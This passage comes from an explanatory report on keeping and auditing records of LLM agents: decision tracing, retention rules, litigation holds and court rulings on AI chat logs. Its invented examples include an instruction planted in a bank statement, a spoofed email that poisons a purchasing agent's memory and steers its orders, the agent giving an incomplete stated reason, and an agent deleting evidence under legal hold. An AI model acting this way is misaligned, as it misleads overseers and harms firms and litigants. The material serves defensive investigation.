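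The lender therefore has to trace each factor from its source document, through every agent that handled it, to the refusal. Guda and colleagues found they had to treat the messages between agents as their main evidence, because a log of each model call on its own would show three agents doing their jobs but not how "irregular" became 71. None of the agent software they used produced a suitable record for each decision without extra work.

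An attacker can also make a notice false, for example by hiding an instruction in a bank statement. If the instruction changes the outcome, the stated reason no longer matches the real one. According to Guda and colleagues, this may breach the accuracy requirement even if nothing else goes wrong. Because the lender may already have sent the notice, it needs to be able to find the affected decisions afterwards as well as prevent attacks.

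The rule requires a lender to give the factors behind a decision, not to explain how the model reached it, so it does not bar language models just because nobody can fully describe how one reaches an answer. A lender can comply more easily if agents only collect the facts and a conventional formula determines the decision. For example, the formula might deduct 30 points for two missed payments and 5 for a short time in the current job. If the applicant falls 20 points below the pass mark, the missed payments are clearly the principal reason. The lender still has to check that the agents read the documents correctly.

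Limiting what a model receives also helps. If no agent received an applicant's age, the lender can use the log to show this, although other facts, such as a graduation date, might reveal the age indirectly.

### Comparison with human employees

Supporters of agents can reply that people's stated reasons are unreliable too. A buyer who has always used Supplier A may say it had the best price without having checked the others. A loan officer may hide a prejudice, or not know he has one. Auditors already allow for this by looking for other evidence before they rely on what a company's managers tell them, which they call a "management representation". Ren and colleagues use the same term for the agent's own account.

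The reply is a good answer to anyone who would accept a buyer's explanation and reject an agent's, but it does not excuse a false explanation. If a loan officer conceals the real reason for a refusal, the lender has also failed to give the applicant accurate reasons.

An investigator can also question a buyer, who risks her job if she lies about what she remembers, while an agent has nothing comparable at stake. Twenty buyers have different habits, so comparing their orders may expose one who favours a friend's company. If one model places all 2,000 orders a year, it may give the same false reason every time, and there are no other buyers' orders to compare with its own.

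An agent's decision is easier to explain than a human buyer's in one respect. The manufacturer can run its agent again from the same starting point with a false notice removed and see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with a person who has already read the notice.

### A false notice in the agent's memory

Ren and colleagues describe an invented trading agent that stores a belief based on an altered headline and later buys shares because of it. Something similar could happen to the purchasing agent, as in this invented log extract. The agent normally buys lactose from Supplier A at €3.00 per kilogram.

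| Day | Entry | Connection to earlier entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email, apparently from Supplier A: no lactose deliveries for a month | None |
| 1 | Note 131: "Supplier A cannot deliver lactose this month"; a buyer approves it | Derived from the email |
| 3 | Order for 6,000 kg of lactose from Supplier C at €3.40 per kg | Note 131 was in the context |
| 4 | Order for magnesium stearate, a lubricant for tablets | Note 131 was not in the context |
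| 5 | Order for 8,000 kg of lactose from Supplier C at €3.40 per kg | Note 131 and the day 3 order were in the context |

On day 9 Supplier A phones to ask why the orders have stopped. No alert has gone off, because the price was within the €3.60 limit and both orders were too small to need approval. The agent's stated reason on day 5 was "Supplier C can deliver this week", which was true but did not mention Supplier A.

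The investigator starts with the day 5 order and works backwards. The context for that order contained Note 131, which came from the email, and the mail server's record shows that the sender's address differed from Supplier A's by one letter. Supplier A confirms that it sent no such notice, and this evidence from outside the firm establishes that the notice was false.

She then works forwards from the note to find every decision it could have affected. She searches the saved contexts, which turns up the two lactose orders and rules out the order on day 4. She also has to follow the links between entries, because the agent might have reworded the claim in a new note or a message to a sub-agent. None of the designs that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded which later decisions had relied on which belief.

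The two orders cost the manufacturer €5,600 more than Supplier A would have charged. A review that began only after a large loss might have missed them. Ren and colleagues cite tests on teams of trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero.

### Rerunning the day 5 order

So far the records show that the agent had the false note in front of it on day 5. They don't show that the note changed the order, since the agent might have preferred Supplier C anyway. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe a method for testing this:

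1. Restore the agent's state from just before the decision, with the same model, settings and data.
2. Run it with its memory as it was.
3. Run it again with one saved memory neutralised and everything else the same.
4. Repeat the pair of runs and take the majority result.

Pan and colleagues neutralise a memory by having a language model remove the suspect part and keep any harmless facts. Note 131 might become "Supplier A sells lactose". The manufacturer must connect the agent to simulated tools so the reruns do not send real emails or place real orders.

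The runs need to be repeated because the agent's choices vary even when the note doesn't change. For this reason, *ConMem* (2026), which compares answers with and without a particular memory, assesses the memory's effect separately from the quality of the answer. If the agent chose Supplier C 60% of the time and Supplier A 40% of the time regardless of the note, a single pair of runs would still show Supplier C with the note and Supplier A without it 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4).

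The rerun may also reach a point that the original never did. Without the note, the agent may email Supplier A for a price, and the log contains no reply to give it. The investigator can avoid inventing one by stopping each run as soon as the agent asks a supplier for a price. In this invented result, she ran each version 20 times:

| Version of day 5 | Asked Supplier A | Asked Supplier C |
|---|---|---|
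| As recorded | 2 | 18 |
| Note 131 neutralised | 13 | 7 |
| Note 131 neutralised, and the day 3 order changed to Supplier A | 19 | 1 |

Neutralising the note made a large difference, but the agent still asked Supplier C in seven runs. The purchase history showed that the last lactose order had gone to Supplier C, which was a result of the false notice. Pan and colleagues keep the earlier history fixed, so their method would measure only the note's direct effect on day 5. The third version also includes the note's indirect effect through day 3.

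Testing one memory at a time can miss a cause. If two notes had both reported that Supplier A was closed, neutralising either one might have changed nothing, and the investigator would have had to neutralise both at once. Testing each of ten notes separately would take 200 runs on top of the original 20, which is practical in an investigation but too slow to do before every order.

The reruns also require the provider to still offer the same version of the model. They show how that version usually behaves, but cannot prove what happened inside the run that produced the real order. Still, with 18 runs against 1, the manufacturer can reasonably tell an inspector that the false notice was the main reason for the day 5 order. It should then withdraw Note 131 by adding a new entry, without deleting the note, and look for later notes based on the same mistake, such as "Supplier C is our usual lactose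 supplier".

Reruns might also explain why the agent ignored Supplier C in October. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes one feature of an agent's stored history at a time, and in one test the order in which records entered the memory affected the decisions. Supplier A came first on the manufacturer's approved list. If the agent asks Supplier C whenever Supplier C is listed first in the reruns, the order of the list probably affected its October choice more than price or delivery did.

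## Deciding which agent records to keep and for how long

The investigator could rerun the day 5 order only because the manufacturer still had the agent's context, its notes and the email they were based on. Much of this material contains personal data or trade secrets that the manufacturer should not keep indefinitely, so it has to work out which items the law treats as records and when it can delete the rest.

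### What makes something a record

Under record-keeping laws, whether a document counts as a record generally depends on what it contains and how people use it, whatever its format. A text message agreeing on a price can be as much a record as a letter.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) applies this principle to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance covers federal agencies, but companies can borrow its tests. A prompt or output probably becomes a record if staff save it in an agency system and then circulate it, rely on it in a decision or use it for other official business. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a record, and rough notes and early drafts that nobody circulated or relied on are usually not records. Agencies can destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the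 later record.

These tests assume that a person reads an output before it takes effect. On 14 October, no employee saw the stock figure of 2,840 kilograms, but the agent relied on it when it ordered another 12,000 kilograms. The manufacturer should treat anything the agent relied on as something the manufacturer itself relied on. The table applies that approach to the agent's material, though regulators have not ruled on most of these cases.

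| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | The instructions in force when the agent drafted a deviation report | An employee's question about the meaning of a word |
| Outputs | An email confirming a price | A summary that nobody opened |
| Intermediate reasoning | Reasoning that a reviewer cited when approving an order | Reasoning about how to lay out a table |
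| Tool calls | A temperature reading used in a report | A calendar check that affected nothing |
| Memory | A note that was in the context when the agent chose a supplier | A note that never entered a later context |
| Unsent drafts | A deviation report saved in the quality system, even if staff later void it | An email that the agent rewrote before sending |

An item can move from the right-hand column to the left. For example, a rejected draft becomes evidence if a supplier disputes an order and the manufacturer uses the draft to show what the agent intended. A firm that deletes rejected drafts immediately can't use them this way.

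### Whether AI exchanges are business communications

Rule 17a-4 requires US brokers to keep the communications they send and receive, including internal memoranda, that relate to their "business as such" (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). This covers a note to a colleague about a customer's order. According to Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, internet searches have historically not counted as records, and lawyers disagree about whether a prompt is more like a search or a note to a colleague.

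In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the procedure, which turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer has not kept the ChatGPT conversation.

They give several arguments that the firm did not have to keep the prompt. A communication passes between people, whereas a prompt is a command to software, like a spreadsheet formula. The rule specifically names internal memoranda, which may imply that it excludes other one-sided text. And a compliance procedure arguably concerns the firm's compliance rather than its securities business.

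On the other hand, the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may be able to read it, and the exchange resembles a conversation between colleagues. The exchange is also good evidence of how the firm reached its decision, which the rule is meant to preserve. Without that record, staff could hide shortcuts from an examiner.

The argument about compliance has been weaker since February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar one from the broker Arete Wealth Management. Arete had argued that some of its staff's texts did not relate to its securities business and that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague. The argument about the provider's staff is also weak, because by the same reasoning any file saved with a cloud storage company could count as a message to that company. The evidence argument is better, but the rule does not require brokers to keep everything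 an examiner might find useful. It is therefore still unsettled whether brokers must keep a record of an employee's private drafting session.

The comparison with a search query fits agents less well. An agent that emails a customer has sent a communication, and one that places an order has created a transaction that other record-keeping rules cover. Messages between sub-agents are harder to classify because they resemble internal memos, but no person writes or reads them.

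FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generated them. A chatbot's replies may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on who receives them, and firms must keep all three, as Plyler explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). In *AI compliance*, a September 2026 discussion, Diana, Craparo and colleagues also considered it clear that firms must capture customers' exchanges with a chatbot, but they found the case for capturing internal use much harder to make.

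Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether internal prompts are records. In its 2025 report, FINRA listed storing prompt and output logs as something firms might do when monitoring generative AI. Its next report, in December 2026, also suggested detailed activity logs for agents, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The SEC planned an October 2026 proposal to clarify or remove the words "business as such", according to *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), but no proposal had appeared by early December.

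In the meantime, Saurack reports that firms are moving towards treating AI exchanges as records. Diana and colleagues describe a compromise in which some firms keep internal chats for longer in their ordinary office software, outside the formal archive, so that the chats still exist if a regulator asks for them.

### Penalties for messages that firms did not keep

Brokers have reason to be cautious. In December 2021 the SEC began bringing cases against firms whose staff had discussed business on channels such as WhatsApp without keeping the messages. It brought about 100 actions and collected more than $2 billion in fines, according to *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). A firm could be fined for failing to keep the messages even if they had not concealed a fraud.

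These cases concerned messages between people, so they do not show how the SEC would treat a missing prompt. But an employee who does business through a personal chatbot account leaves the same kind of gap in the firm's records. A complete ban on AI tools might make this worse by driving staff to unapproved ones. It is safer for a broker to provide an approved tool that saves prompts and responses.

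Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to impose large penalties over AI prompts, since Commissioner Hester Peirce has criticised the earlier cases as overreach. This gives limited reassurance to a firm setting a retention policy, because the SEC may have different leaders by the time the retention period ends. For example, if a message from December 2026 is a required communication, the broker must keep it until December 2029.

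### How long to keep each record

Retention periods depend on the type of record, and none of the rules in the table sets a special period for LLM agents.

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(a) | Core records, such as daily records of trades | 6 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b) | Business communications and many other records, including order records | 3 years |
| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | Phone calls and electronic communications about client orders and the firm's own trades | 5 years, or up to 7 if the regulator asks |
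| EU Directive 2017/1572, Article 9 | Medicine batch documentation | 1 year after the batch expires or 5 years after its certification, whichever is longer |
| US GMP, 21 CFR 211.180 | Medicine batch records | Usually 1 year after the batch expires |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |

Brokers must keep records easily accessible for the first two years of either SEC period. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law may change it. A firm that deleted all its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act but still break a trading or medicine rule.

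The retention periods for medicine records start long after the agent acts. The lactose from the October order arrived on 19 October 2026. Suppose the last batch made with it is certified as fit for sale on 1 March 2027 and expires at the end of February 2030. US GMP would require the batch records until the end of February 2031, and the EU directive until 1 March 2032. If the manufacturer files the order with the batch documentation, it has to keep the order for more than five years. Nobody knows which batches will use the lactose when the agent places the order, so the manufacturer has to set the deletion date later, using the lot number to trace those batches.

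Some of a broker's retention periods also start only when the broker stops using a record. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep each version of its supervisory procedures until three years after it stops using that version. If an agent's instructions serve as part of those procedures from 2026 until 2030, the broker must keep them until 2033.

For one type of record, a report on unusual activity in customer accounts, SEC rules in the eCFR let a broker recreate the report when an examiner asks, instead of keeping it for 18 months. If the software has changed, the broker must explain the changes or supply the settings behind the original report. This works only if the software can produce the same report again, so a firm should not delete an LLM agent's output on the assumption that the agent can reproduce it.

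### Unalterable storage and the audit-trail alternative

Rule 17a-4 originally required brokers to keep electronic records only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, often called WORM ("write once, read many") storage, as Forvis Mazars' *Know Your Obligations for Preserving and Providing Records* (2022) explains. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative to reflect two decades of advances in record-keeping technology, according to its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025).

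Under the alternative, staff can change or delete a record, but the audit trail must show every change and deletion and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to recreate the original record. With either form of storage, the system must automatically check that it has stored records completely and accurately, and the broker must have a backup system or another way to keep the records accessible.

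WORM storage suits the gateway's log of tool calls because that log should accept only additions. Even an agent that obtained an administrator's password could not erase its entries. The audit-trail form is better for the agent's memory and draft reports, which change during normal work.

If the agent writes a password or an employee's medical details to a log in WORM storage, the manufacturer cannot remove them until the retention period ends. A broker using the audit-trail form would have the same problem with a required record, because it must be able to recreate whatever it deletes. The gateway should therefore screen entries before storing them.

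### Laws that require deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it for the purpose they use it for, and gives people the right to have it erased in certain cases. The purchasing agent's log contains such data, including the names and emails of suppliers' staff, and a deviation report may name the operator who left a storeroom door open.

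Suppose that operator leaves the company and asks the manufacturer to erase his name. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the manufacturer can refuse to the extent that EU or national law requires it to keep the data, so his name can stay in the batch documentation. The exception does not cover 40 saved contexts that mention him if the manufacturer keeps them only in case they are useful. The manufacturer needs a separate justification for those, such as a legal claim. The exception also does not cover duties under US law, so a firm subject to the GDPR could not use it to justify keeping a message solely to comply with Rule 17a-4.

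US privacy rules also make a large log a liability. Under the SEC's Regulation S-P, firms must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, including access at a vendor. Saurack advises firms to bind AI vendors to the same standards and to check that those vendors do not train models on client data. FINRA warns that agents working with sensitive data may store or disclose it unintentionally. An intruder could steal any copy of a customer's bank statement kept in an agent's saved context.

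Removing names and prices from the log reduces this risk, but the manufacturer can no longer rerun a decision from the agent's exact input. It could instead replace each sensitive value with a code and keep the key in a separate store that only investigators can open. The coded log would still be personal data under the GDPR as long as the key existed. Where the task allows it, it is better to remove the personal data before the model receives the context, as Guda and colleagues require, because the log can then be exact without containing that data.

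The provider may have its own copy, which it keeps or deletes on its own terms. Providers of consumer chatbots may keep conversations and use them to train later models. Under business terms, a provider might instead delete its copy after 30 days. That would be good for privacy, but an investigator who needed the context a year later couldn't get it from the provider. The manufacturer should keep its own log and use the contract to limit how long the provider keeps anything.

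### How much data an agent produces

Suppose the manufacturer extends its agent to every site and department, so that it handles 2,000 tasks a day. Each task takes 40 model calls, and the saved text of each call averages 100 kilobytes (kB).

| Period | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,000 tasks × 40 calls × 100 kB | 8 GB |
| One year | 8 GB × 365 | 2.9 TB |
| Five years | 2.92 TB × 5 | 14.6 TB |

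At an assumed price of €20 per terabyte per month, storing all 14.6 TB would cost about €3,500 a year.

Most of this text is repetition, because each call sends the earlier context again. If the context grows steadily from 20 kB at the first call to 180 kB at the last, the 40 calls total 4,000 kB but contain only about 180 kB of distinct text. Saving each new piece once, with a list of which pieces went into each call, would reduce the five-year total to about 0.7 TB. The manufacturer would need to test that it could rebuild each context exactly, especially if its software shortens long contexts.

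Reading the records costs far more than storing them. The agent completes 730,000 tasks a year. If an investigation covers 1% of them and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes about 1,217 hours and costs about €61,000 at €50 an hour. That is 17 times the annual cost of storing five years of logs. Even if a legally compliant archive cost ten times as much as ordinary storage, the review would still cost more.

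The manufacturer can reduce the work by making records easy to find. An investigator who searches by lot number may need to read only the few tasks that involved lot L-5518, while a keyword search for "lactose" might leave her thousands to sort through. The log should therefore record the lot number and supplier in separate fields, alongside the job number.

### Keeping everything or selecting

The best argument for keeping every record is that nobody knows in advance which task will matter. Saving contexts only for large or suspicious orders would have discarded the evidence of the false notice about Supplier A.

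Selecting records by hand is also impractical. At one minute per task, an employee would need 33 hours to review a day's 2,000 tasks. Automatic capture is becoming easier to buy. In November 2026, Archive Intel introduced a connection that copies employees' conversations with Claude into a firm's compliance archive (Almazora, 2026, *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants*).

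The US securities industry's main trade association, SIFMA, argues that brokers already keep too much. In SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. About 44% of firms had never permanently deleted communications they had decided they did not need to keep. Brokers' annual storage costs ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million per firm. SIFMA's larger complaint is that firms, regulators and litigants must all search through this low-value material.

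The survey was small and informal, it covered communications rather than agent logs, and SIFMA was using it to lobby for looser rules. SEC staff gave a much lower estimate in a Federal Register notice (2025), which put the time spent preserving records under Rule 17a-4 at an average of 254 hours a year per broker. But that average is across some 3,300 brokers and doesn't count time spent reviewing records. The high costs at the largest firms still suggest that the assumed €20 per terabyte leaves out much of what a compliant archive costs.

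Selective capture has a weakness particular to agents. The obvious rule, keeping records only of tasks that produced an order, an email or a report, would miss omissions. If the agent read a temperature alarm and wrongly decided not to draft a deviation report, the task would have produced nothing, and the manufacturer would delete the only evidence of the mistake.

A reasonable compromise is to keep everything at first and delete by category later. The manufacturer could keep all contexts for six months, which gives staff time to notice most problems. After that, it would keep the full context for any task that contributed to a GMP record or an order, and for any task in which the agent read a measurement outside its limits, whether or not a report followed. It would keep these contexts for as long as it keeps the related batch documentation. For other tasks, it could keep the gateway's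 short entries without names and delete the rest, unless a legal hold applied.

The six-month period is a judgement, and some mistakes will take longer to discover. The manufacturer should record how old each problem was when staff discovered it. If investigators regularly need contexts that are eight months old, the period is too short.

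## Preserving and producing agent records in litigation

The manufacturer must suspend its six-month deletion schedule for relevant records once it can reasonably expect a US lawsuit. Suppose that on 9 June 2026 its agent emailed Supplier C, an American company, to say that the manufacturer would buy 40,000 kilograms of lactose in the autumn at €3.40 per kilogram, or €136,000 in total. Supplier C turned away another customer to reserve the lactose, but the agent, which could spend only €50,000 per order, never placed the order. On 2 December Supplier C's sales director phoned the manufacturer's head of purchasing and threatened to sue in a federal court in New York. A letter from Supplier C's lawyers arrived on 14 December.

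The June task produced no order or GMP record, so its context is due for deletion on 9 December. The manufacturer will lose that context if it waits for the lawyers' letter before acting.

### From the first threat to handing over records

The US duty has four steps:

1. Recognise that a lawsuit is likely. The duty often begins before anyone files a claim. An ordinary complaint about a late payment would rarely be enough, but the phone call on 2 December probably is.
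2. Issue a legal hold. The firm's lawyers work out which people and systems have relevant material and tell them in writing what to keep.
3. Suspend deletion. Automatic schedules must stop for this material, as a New York federal court explained in 2003 in Zubulake v. UBS Warburg.
4. Search and produce. Once the case is under way, the other side requests records. The firm must hand over those that are relevant, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case, given the cost and the amount at stake.

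A hold notice usually goes to the employees who keep the records. There may be no employee who keeps an agent's memory, so the notice should name an administrator for each system the agent uses.

### Rule 37(e) and lost electronic evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a court can do when a party loses electronic evidence. Before the current version took effect in December 2015, federal courts applied different standards. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, lists several appeals courts that had allowed an "adverse inference", a conclusion that the lost evidence was unfavourable, even when the party had only been negligent. The drafting committee wrote, in a note reproduced by e-Discovery Team, that fear of severe sanctions had led firms to put excessive effort into preservation.

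The table applies the current rule to the June context, assuming that the manufacturer let the schedule delete it on 9 December.

| Question | Answer for the June context |
|---|---|
| Should the firm have preserved it? | Yes, from 2 December |
| Did the firm lose it by failing to take reasonable steps? | Probably, because nobody paused the schedule in the week after the call |
| Can the firm restore or replace it? | Only partly. Both companies have the email, but no other record shows everything the agent had read |
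| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | Perhaps. Supplier C may say that a buyer's instruction in the context authorised the promise |
| Did the firm intend to deprive the other side of it? | No, if an administrator simply forgot |

Given these answers, the court could order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" (the rule, as quoted in Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)*). For example, it might bar the manufacturer from arguing that no buyer had authorised the email.

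The court can go further only if it finds intent. It may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against the party that lost the material. Allman (2024) describes the requirement as "specific intent", so even serious carelessness is not enough. But if the head of purchasing had told the administrator to let the schedule run until the lawyers wrote, Supplier C would have good evidence of intent.

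English rules are more explicit about outside companies. In the Business and Property Courts, a firm that knows it may become a party to a case must suspend the deletion of relevant documents and notify relevant staff in writing. It must also take reasonable steps to stop third parties, which would include an agent's provider, from deleting documents they hold for it. In most EU countries, parties don't have to search for everything relevant to the other side's requests, as they do in the US. A party there usually has to ask the court for particular documents, so Supplier C might never learn that the saved context existed.

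### The order to keep ChatGPT's deleted logs

The best-documented dispute over preserving AI logs arose in copyright cases against OpenAI in the federal court in New York. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces them in its answers. Users' conversations are evidence of what ChatGPT reproduces, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

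In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to the software developer Willison (2025), the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI had previously kept API outputs for 30 days.

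OpenAI replied that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang answered with a hypothetical user who had found a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying. This person might ask OpenAI to delete those chats after hearing about the lawsuit. The deleted conversations would then contain more evidence of copying than the ones OpenAI kept, so a sample of the remaining logs would be misleading. In its June objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI told the district judge that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

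OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 because the two sides agreed to end it, not because a judge had found it excessive. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. The parties' duties under Rule 37(e) did not change.

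Based on these orders, Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) recommend in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that a company set disputed data aside instead of destroying it, and record the volume, cost and privacy effects of doing so. The company can use this record to negotiate a narrower duty to preserve data.

### Twenty million conversations

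OpenAI (2025) says it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where it cannot search their text. The parties therefore needed a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations connected to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

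OpenAI argued that the other conversations belonged to people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. Removing names does not make a discussion of someone's finances or immigration status any less private. The company also called Wang inconsistent for refusing to make the Times hand over its own AI chat logs.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025. She later explained that conversations without copied text were also relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the protections she considered sufficient: reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the material.

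District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That test gives a magistrate judge a lot of freedom, so another court could still prefer a targeted search.

A full sample is suited to finding out how often something happens. A search by supplier should be enough for a dispute about one email. Supplier C might reasonably ask for more if it claimed that the manufacturer knew its agent often made unauthorised promises. The manufacturer could then offer a random sample of the agent's emails to other suppliers, with names and prices removed.

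According to the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI's first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data unusable. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). These logs predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop its models from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

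In the July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its API logs. They also say that OpenAI kept deleting after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations chosen for the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions.

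OpenAI responded in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing the publishers of wanting an "end run around proving their case". A ruling on the motion could show how strictly the court applies Rule 37(e) to AI logs.

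### Whether conversations with AI are privileged

A party can withhold some relevant records from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Neither would normally cover the June email or its context, because these are ordinary business records. Material that staff create after a dispute begins is harder to classify.

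Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges in New York, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He knew at the time that he was the target of an investigation, and he later gave the reports to his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the roughly 31 documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators. The documents weren't work product either, because his lawyers had not asked him to make them. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over anything from his lawyers that he typed into Claude.

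In another decision, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused the defendants' demand for everything about the plaintiff's use of AI. Sohyon Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes the judge's view that AI programs are "tools, not persons". According to SHRR's *Are AI Conversations Protected Like Lawyer Conversations?*, a party gives up work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

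The rulings differ partly because the facts and the type of protection differed. Warner represented herself, and her case did not raise attorney-client privilege, which a client can lose by sharing the communication with any outsider. National Law Review treats the rulings as answers to different questions. Some disagreement remains about work product. Rakoff limits it to material prepared by lawyers or at their request, and expressly rejected an earlier New York ruling that did not. The federal rule for civil cases also mentions material prepared by a party itself, so the judge in Supplier C's case could take the broader view.

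Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's decision flawed and suggest that a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. The translator example is a good objection to denying privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, since a human translator isn't one either. It is a weaker objection to the point about confidentiality, because a human translator can be bound to secrecy, while the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose what Heppner wrote. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision.

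Neither case involved a company using a business AI account on its lawyers' instructions. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. WLF (2026) lists non-public tools and different privacy policies among the issues Rakoff left open.

Until courts answer these questions, the manufacturer's lawyers should give written instructions for any reruns of the June task and use an account with strong confidentiality terms. The results might then be protected, but the saved context would not be, because a business record does not become privileged when a lawyer studies it. The manufacturer should also block the agent's access to its lawyers' emails. Otherwise the agent could send legal advice to the provider and copy it into logs that the manufacturer has to produce.

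### Applying a hold to an agent

An agent's material can disappear through normal use, whereas a file on a shared drive usually stays until someone deletes it. The agent replaces old notes with new ones, and the software around the model discards contexts when tasks end, so keeping this material means changing how the software works. *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* describes intervening in a system's routine operation as part of a legal hold. The 2015 rule replaced the one those notes explain, but firms still need to intervene in this way.

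The manufacturer can keep its agent running during a hold. It should copy the whole memory store on the first day, then save each new version of a note without overwriting the previous one. Maatman and colleagues advise firms to list their AI data before any dispute arises, including prompts, outputs, telemetry and embeddings (numerical versions of text used for searching). They also recommend controls that can pause deletion for a single user, region or product. With such a control, the manufacturer could preserve everything about Supplier C without keeping all the other contexts.

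The provider may have evidence that the manufacturer lacks. A party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and many US courts hold that a firm controls a document if it has a contractual right to obtain it. The manufacturer might therefore have to request its logs from the provider. But if the provider deletes logs after 30 days, its copy of the June exchange would have been gone by 9 July. The provider may also say that business customers' logs are not its responsibility. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI has told the court that it has no possession, custody or control of enterprise ChatGPT logs.

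The agent could also delete evidence itself. Suppose its job is to tidy the document store, and on 5 December it deletes a folder called "Old supplier correspondence" that is under hold. Adding the hold notice to its instructions would have been weak protection, since agents in Yu and colleagues' tests often broke policies they had been given. The manufacturer should remove the agent's permission to delete or overwrite files on the day the hold begins. If the manufacturer relied on an instruction alone, Supplier C could argue that it had not taken reasonable steps.

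### Whose intent counts when an agent deletes evidence

No US court appears to have decided whose intent counts under Rule 37(e) when an AI agent deletes evidence. The rule's severe measures require intent by "the party", here the manufacturer.

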